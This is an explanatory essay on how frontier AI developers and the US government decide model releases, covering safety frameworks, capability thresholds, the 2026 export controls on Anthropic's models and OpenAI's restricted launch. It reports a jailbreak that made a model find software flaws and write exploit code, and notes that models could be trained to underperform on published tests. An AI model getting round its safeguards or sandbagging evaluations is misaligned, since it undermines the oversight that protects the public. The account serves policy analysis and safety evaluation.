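# Common safety standards for AI developers and predictable rules on deployment

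## What developers must decide before a release, and who sets the rules

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the most capable ones that exist today. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, a frontier developer has to judge whether the model can do anything dangerous enough to need precautions and, if so, whether the precautions are good enough. So far, developers have written most of the rules for that judgement themselves, though some governments now require them to publish those rules. It is still an open question whether all developers should follow the same rules, who should write them, and how much a developer should know in advance about what it may release.

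After training a model, which can take several months, a company knows only some of what the model can do. Staff and outside experts test it, and the company can then release it to everyone, restrict it to selected customers, add protections first, or hold it back. Test results seldom settle the choice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, set out the reasons early. Testers cannot try every task a general-purpose model might do, and some abilities improve abruptly from one model to the next. After release, users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to other software, and determined users get around protections. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or a thief has copied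 them, nobody can recall the model.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if the model makes the harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model, so providing a recipe that anyone can find in a library does not count. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which specified safeguards become necessary. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, or protecting the model's weights from theft.

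Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the upper one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The evidence was mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treated as notable. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic was not sure the model had reached the lower threshold but treated it as if it had, and judged "with some uncertainty" that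 it fell short of the upper one.

Anthropic then released the same weights in two forms. It gave the general public Fable 5.1, which had blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, and gave vetted users Mythos 5.1, which had looser blocks. Such blocks can be broad. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other work.

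On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was also a deployment decision, because deployment includes use inside the company.

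OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, while its predecessor refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The company had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first.

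A model that refuses 91.5% of requests still lets through about one in twelve. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, and together they may well be enough, but "sufficiently" is a judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement about a model it wanted to release.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a standard mapping from test results to decisions, with a separate category for inconclusive results.

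| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Releases it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches closely, perhaps for 12 months |
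| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Adds safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and bans on some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Does not deploy it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

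Both 2026 models belong roughly in the third row. The table does not define the boundaries between rows, and its authors conceded that they did not know where to set the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous".

### How the first rules came about

The same white paper divided regulation into three building blocks. The first is a process for setting safety standards that involves experts, companies and consumer representatives. The second is giving regulators visibility into what developers are doing, through registration, reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a means of making developers comply, which could range from voluntary certification to fines and licences. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was a useful first step but would probably not be enough. They also worried that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology,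 burden safety research, and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, addressed the first two blocks (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for testing powerful models. Section 4.2 required companies to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. Until the government defined better criteria, this requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A few months earlier, the white paper had mentioned 10^26 as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. Section 4.2 only required companies to report, so a company could submit alarming test results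 and still release the model.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025. According to CIO Dive, he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. A developer planning two years ahead could see from this that a rule made by executive order can end on the day a new president takes office.

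In the meantime, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text is archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also pledged, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, which would have been a step towards a common standard. Later summits turned to investment, sovereignty and adoption instead, according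 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Five sources of rules

Developers can now consult several kinds of rules to find out what they may deploy, but some give much more complete guidance than others.

A developer's most immediate source of rules is its own safety framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for stopping a deployment. A developer's engineers and customers can learn from its framework what management intends to approve, but only until management rewrites it, which is common. For example, the upper threshold for weapons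 in the version of Anthropic's framework that METR quoted concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, but by September 2026 it concerned the replacement of scarce specialists.

Under a voluntary agreement, several developers make the same promise to each other or to a government. The main example is the Seoul commitments, under which each signatory must set thresholds and respect them. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, two companies could both meet the commitments and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The only penalty for a company that breaks its commitments is damage to its reputation.

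A transparency requirement is a legal duty to publish or report safety information. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The duty to comply gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary. However, the law does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each developer must publicly set its own limit and then keep to it, which also gives it a reason to promise little.

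Under a binding safety standard, the lawmaker or regulator sets the tests, thresholds and safeguards. The developer compares its results with the published standard, decides whether it may release, and faces a penalty if it was wrong. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Existing law only partly sets such a standard. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for measurable risk tiers, but each signatory defines its own. CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks and found four obligations common to all of them, but no common limit on acceptable risk. The four were to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

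A licence is permission in advance. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that a developer would receive by showing that it meets specified safety standards, much as a drug company must show that its product has passed proper testing. They also considered licences for development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before then, but they thought either kind of licensing justified only for the riskiest activities. A licence can impose the same requirements as a binding standard, but under a standard the developer releases on its own reading of the rules and may be penalised for a mistake later, while under a licence it waits for approval and then knows where it stands. Licensing is predictable only if the criteria are public. If a government approves releases case by case without published criteria, a developer can't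 tell what it may deploy until it receives a decision.

### Five tests of predictability

Developers can plan around a rule if they know it before they spend money on a model, it is the same for every developer, outsiders can check whether a model complies, decisions under it have deadlines, and developers can appeal. These conditions don't depend on how strict the rule is. A flat ban on new models would meet all five, as would a law that permitted everything.

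Developers can prepare for a rule they know in advance, even if they can't predict how it will apply to their model. Under the 2023 order, a company could work out before training whether it would pass 10^26 operations. With a capability threshold, it cannot be sure whether the finished model will pass, but it can know what the threshold is and which safeguards apply above it, and build those safeguards while the model trains. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the current federal policy on reviewing models before release, gives developers less advance information. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

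Common standards can place a lighter burden on a start-up than on a large company. A published size cut-off applies to every developer in the same way, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to keep the burden on smaller developers low. Standards are not common if two companies with equally capable models face different demands, either because each wrote its own rule or because an official treated them differently.

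Standard-setters who insist on numerical thresholds may end up measuring the wrong thing. The Seoul signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is easy when the threshold is a score above 0.80 on a fixed set of tasks. It is harder to assess whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a rare specialist, because someone has to weigh conflicting expert opinions, but that question is closer to the actual danger. One of Anthropic's automatically scored tests asked the model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic now doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so it intends to drop the test.

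Reviews need deadlines because a review that never ends has the same effect as a ban. Under the June 2026 order, developers who volunteer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. CIO Dive reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of the president's advisers thought was too long. But a limit on the access period is weaker than a deadline for a decision, which would require officials to answer by a set date and make clear in advance what happens if they don't.

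Finally, an appeal needs a second decision-maker and published grounds for overturning the first decision. The June 2026 order creates no right that a company could enforce in court against the government. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, so on paper there is no refusal to appeal. This is reasonable as long as a company can in practice decline the review and release its model anyway. If officials can hold up the release, the company has nothing to challenge under the order.

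## How the US government handled releases in 2026 without published rules

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and kept it from the public over safety concerns. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation until then. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how quickly that changed. By 5 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, and the White House was considering an executive order to have the government vet new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. Also on 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

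The White House pulled a planned order on 21 May. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, but the voluntary 30-day review it described did not exist yet. The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set the classified benchmark and work with developers to design a framework for the review.

The order left out much of what a developer would want to know. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before a developer shares a covered model with "other trusted partners", a step earlier than public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with such partners, so a developer and the government could in principle keep it there indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary review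 would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves federal agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict a model already on the market.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

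On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, as it later did with version 5.1. The public got Fable 5. A small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, got Mythos 5, which had fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

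At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

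Export controls usually restrict goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains how Lutnick applied them to a model that customers use over the internet. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which exports need a licence. The department can do this by publishing a rule or by privately sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

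Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that public information about the models gave some factual basis for that concern, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

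Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the model itself. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think the department already had it.

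In principle, Americans could have gone on using both models. But export law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking people at login would not have been enough. Companies had built the models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, so a request from an American firm's account could come from a foreign employee, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

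Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its blocks and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

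Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders had no government account to compare it with. Just Security observed at the time that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

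No published rule specified which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model, and this question lay behind the dispute. Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous ones. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that no developer can currently prevent all narrow ones. It argued that a standard requiring recall over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Whether Fable 5 stayed available therefore depended on whether the department would tolerate narrow jailbreaks, which Anthropic had no way to know before the launch.

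### GPT-5.6 and the return of Anthropic's models

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

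OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, gives two explanations for the limited launch. OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest of three versions, did not reach the company's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI wrote that it chose stronger safeguards and a phased release because such tests cannot cover every use. It also wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request. Altman said publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. The limit covered all three versions, including Terra, which OpenAI says performs about as well as GPT-5.5, a model already on the market.

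Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. As far as outsiders know, no law compelled OpenAI to cooperate, but it had good reason to agree because its main competitor had just lost a model overnight.

Anthropic's models came back in stages. On 26 June, the day of OpenAI's preview, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Controls on Mythos 5 remained for everyone else, and those on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude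 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 remained restricted to a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to widen access, but said that it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

The public knows only part of what Anthropic did in return. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and did not elaborate. In its own account, Anthropic says that it trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and that this blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic made four further promises:

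- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- to notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing

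Another developer still could not tell from this list which steps were necessary. The new filter might have been enough, or the promises might have mattered more. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which a developer cannot test for.

OpenAI waited until 8 July. Axios reported that day that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

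### The framework that the White House kept secret

For a few weeks, it looked as if the government would publish rules. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government and AI companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who would get access in the US and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week.

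On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry partners would take place the next day. The official gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

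In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The large companies had by then read it in a White House preview that largely excluded open-source developers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the companies already in the lead.

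The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears to have remained unpublished since.

### What companies and former officials could not find out

Dean Ball is a former White House official who, according to LBC, contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, he complained that literally nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. As far as he could see, even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

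If Ball was right that the rules did not exist, the problem was worse than secrecy, because officials had nothing to publish and even a well-connected company could not learn the rules by asking. The events of June fit Ball's description fairly well, since officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time five weeks before the framework was due. The government completed the framework in August, which suggests that it has settled on some requirements, although outsiders cannot tell how specific they are.

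Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". He wanted to avoid a system of one-off licences, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said it had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases. That was an overstatement, or at least the moratorium did not last, since both companies' models were widely available within two weeks. Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for answers because they feared being put under export controls themselves. Officials are less likely to learn about problems with the rules if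 companies are afraid to ask about them.

Both affected companies asked for rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both were pressing the administration to write down the review that Trump's order had envisaged.

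Critics went further and said that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, argued the point at length in an article for the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but he argues that the government had taken over the functions of a licensing authority because it decided what standards a model must meet, who could use it early, and when the public could have it. He regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer.

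The charge is strongest in Anthropic's case, where the government imposed a literal licence requirement. In OpenAI's case, it depends on an inference about why the company agreed. The companies also faced the delays of a licensing system without the protection that a licence normally gives once a company has passed review. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks before the launch, but the Commerce Department restricted it three days afterwards.

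### The case for discretion

The administration had a serious reason to act. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Such abilities were only a few months old, and no regulator had thresholds ready for them. Officials who learned of a way around the safeguards could not know at first whether it was trivial, and waiting until they were certain would have left the model open to foreign intelligence services. A staged release also lets the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it.

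Some critics accept much of this. Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mayer Brown notes that the department used the tools it had and can write narrower controls later. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, starts from the premise that security review before release is reasonable, because governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

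There is also a good argument for secrecy, but it covers only the tests, and the White House has withheld the whole framework. A published set of hacking tasks would show adversaries what worries the government, and developers could train their models to do well on it, or to do badly on purpose. De Mooy points to older export controls, under which the government published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware, and kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing those methods.

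A threshold for hacking ability is harder to write than a key length, but OpenAI defined its Critical threshold in a few lines of plain language. The government could state its own threshold in similar terms and keep the test tasks secret. Publishing deadlines, possible outcomes and rules on who counts as a trusted partner would reveal even less that an adversary could use.

The government had a better excuse for lacking published rules in June, when the problem was new, than in October. Khan rejected that excuse even for June. He thought the risks had been predictable, and that the administration had dismissed them and so had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. Whether or not he was right, officials had finished a framework by August, so they could no longer say they lacked the time to write one.

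How well discretion works also depends on the quality of the officials who use it and on whether anyone checks them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review presumably saved time, but it also left other agencies with no formal chance to ask whether the bypass was serious or whether a limit on foreigners would also cut off American hospitals and banks.

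### The five tests of predictability

Neither company knew the rules before it invested in its model. Anthropic learned three days after the launch that it needed a licence, and OpenAI's staff heard about the limited preview two days before it began. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. Companies that have read the August framework may now be able to do so, but a start-up or open-source group that has not seen it cannot.

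The government also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic received a binding order with criminal penalties after its release, while OpenAI received a request before its own. There may be a good explanation, since Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard of the bypass. But Anthropic said GPT-5.5, on which the government put no controls, could do everything shown in Amazon's report. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether that suspicion is correct.

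Outsiders could not check whether any model complied because they did not know the requirements. De Mooy reports that they also lost a source of evidence days after Trump signed the order, when the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The public learned from Anthropic, not the center, that the center's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. De Mooy also reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, although the government had published no criteria for choosing those organisations.

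Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for about 12, both shorter than the 30 days in the executive order. However, officials decided when each period ended, and OpenAI could only tell its customers that a broad release would come "in the coming weeks". Even under the order, a developer does not know when the 30 days start, on what grounds officials may extend them, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes that the developer should be free to release its model when the time expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

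Neither company had a practical way to appeal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic complied under protest and negotiated every day for two weeks, which was probably a faster way to get its models back than suing. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because officials had only made a request and the company had agreed to it.

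## What unclear release rules cost developers and investors

Government control over releases can cost a developer money in three ways. A delay costs the income the model would have earned in the meantime, even if the developer knew about the wait years ahead. Officials may also block the release, leaving the developer with a model it paid for but cannot sell. Uncertainty adds a third cost, because the developer must spend its money before it learns how long it will wait or whether officials will stop the release. Publishing the rules without loosening them would remove only this third cost. The expense of complying with rules, including the laws of several states, is separate.

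### How soon a model has to earn back its cost

Dean Ball argued that even short delays are expensive. In a 26 June post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that frontier models cost an enormous amount to train and earn much of it back in the few months after release. Then better models appear, competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable part of a model's life. Ball had a stake in the question because he was moving to OpenAI to build a policy team, as he explained in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

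Prices partly support his argument. According to Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about a thirty-sixth as much as GPT-5.5 for input text and less than a hundredth as much for output text. Even so, roughly 95% of business use still runs on frontier models. Businesses evidently pay a large premium for the best models, and a developer that falls behind risks losing it. It is harder to establish how fast the premium disappears, because the published revenue figures cover whole companies, not single models.

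Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of what falling behind costs a developer. Its revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considered this slow by the company's standards and attributed it to several unpopular models, customers' concerns about data retention with Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Falling behind apparently slowed Anthropic's growth, but a company that earned nearly all its money in the first months after each model's release would probably have grown much less.

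The June controls did not obviously reduce revenue either. Before them, Anthropic expected to take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported that it took in more than $11.5 billion, although Fable 5 was off the market for most of the quarter's last three weeks. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also planned to give subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, which covered much of the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

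Ball could still be right, because such totals could easily hide a loss of the size he had in mind. In May, Anthropic's sales were running at about $47 billion a year, or $900 million a week. If a tenth of those sales had depended on Fable 5, losing the model for 19 days would have cost about $245 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The effect on profit would have been proportionally larger. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50% and its projected operating profit for the quarter at $559 million. At that margin, the lost sales would have reduced the profit by more than a fifth.

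The profit is so thin because of training costs. An anonymous investment memo from Galileo Research (2026), citing leaked accounts, claims that both Anthropic and OpenAI would be close to an operating profit without training costs. The memo is weak evidence, but if it is right, a developer has little room in an ordinary quarter to absorb the cost of a model it can't sell.

### Spending the money before the answer arrives

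In 1983, Ben Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty gives a firm a reason to delay an investment that it can't easily undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option. If it waits, it may learn that the project would fail, and avoid the loss. Investing now gives up that chance, so a project that looks slightly profitable may not be worth starting yet.

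Waiting has this value only if the firm can't get its money back and lacks important information that it will learn later. Training a frontier model fits these conditions well. The developer can't resell the computing time, although it can reuse some of the data and methods and may be able to use the model internally.

An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. Training a model costs $1,700 million. If the developer releases it on the planned date, it brings in $100 million a week at first, after the cost of running it. This income then shrinks continuously at a rate of 5% a week as better models appear, so it halves about every 14 weeks. The decline starts on the planned date even if the release is late, because competitors don't wait. With a delay of *d* weeks, total income in millions is

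(100 ÷ 0.05) × e^(−0.05*d*) = 2,000 × e^(−0.05*d*)

and profit is that amount minus 1,700.

| What happens (invented figures) | Expected profit, $ million |
|---|---|
| Prompt release | 300 |
| A two-week review, known in advance | about 110 |
| Even odds of no delay or four weeks | about 119 |
| A 20% chance of a total block, with the answer before training | 240 |
| A 20% chance of a total block, with the answer after training | −100 |

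A two-week delay removes nearly two thirds of the profit, because the developer loses its two best weeks while its training costs stay the same. A delay of three and a quarter weeks removes all of it. These figures illustrate Ball's argument, which applies to predictable reviews as much as to unpredictable ones.

Uncertainty about the length of a short delay does much less harm. The developer that has even odds of no delay or a four-week delay earns slightly more on average than the one that knows it will wait two weeks, because each further week costs a little less than the week before. The average wait affects earnings far more here than the variation around it.

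If there is instead a one-in-five chance that the government blocks the model, the developer's decision depends on when it learns the answer. If it learns only after training, it spends $1,700 million for an expected revenue of $1,600 million, and would do better not to train the model. If it learns before training, it spends nothing on a blocked model and earns $300 million on an allowed one, for an expected profit of $240 million. The government is equally strict in both cases. Its strictness lowers the expected profit from $300 million to $240 million, and a late answer removes the rest by keeping a sensible developer out of the market.

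The project stays worthwhile as long as the developer gets the answer before spending $1,200 million. If the answer came after a quarter of the budget, or $425 million, had been spent, the expected profit would be $155 million. Even a provisional ruling halfway through training would be enough to make the project worthwhile.

A frontier developer often can't wait for an answer, as a firm does in the textbook version, because it would lose the same weeks of income waiting as it would to a review. In the example, a developer that postponed training by more than about three weeks to get its answer would have no profit left.

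The example's assumptions favor Ball's argument. It gives the model a thin profit margin. If training cost $1,000 million instead, the developer would expect to earn $600 million even with a 20% chance of a block and no early answer, and it would go ahead. A total block is also an extreme outcome, since Fable 5 came back and Mythos 5 kept some customers. And if a review held up every developer for the same two weeks, competing models would arrive later too, so each developer's income would shrink more slowly during the wait than if it alone were delayed.

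### What happened when the FDA published its criteria

The closest evidence on published criteria comes from medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second. According to an earlier version of the study, in Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), the data covered 847 devices over three decades, and the comparison allowed for differences between companies, medical specialties and years.

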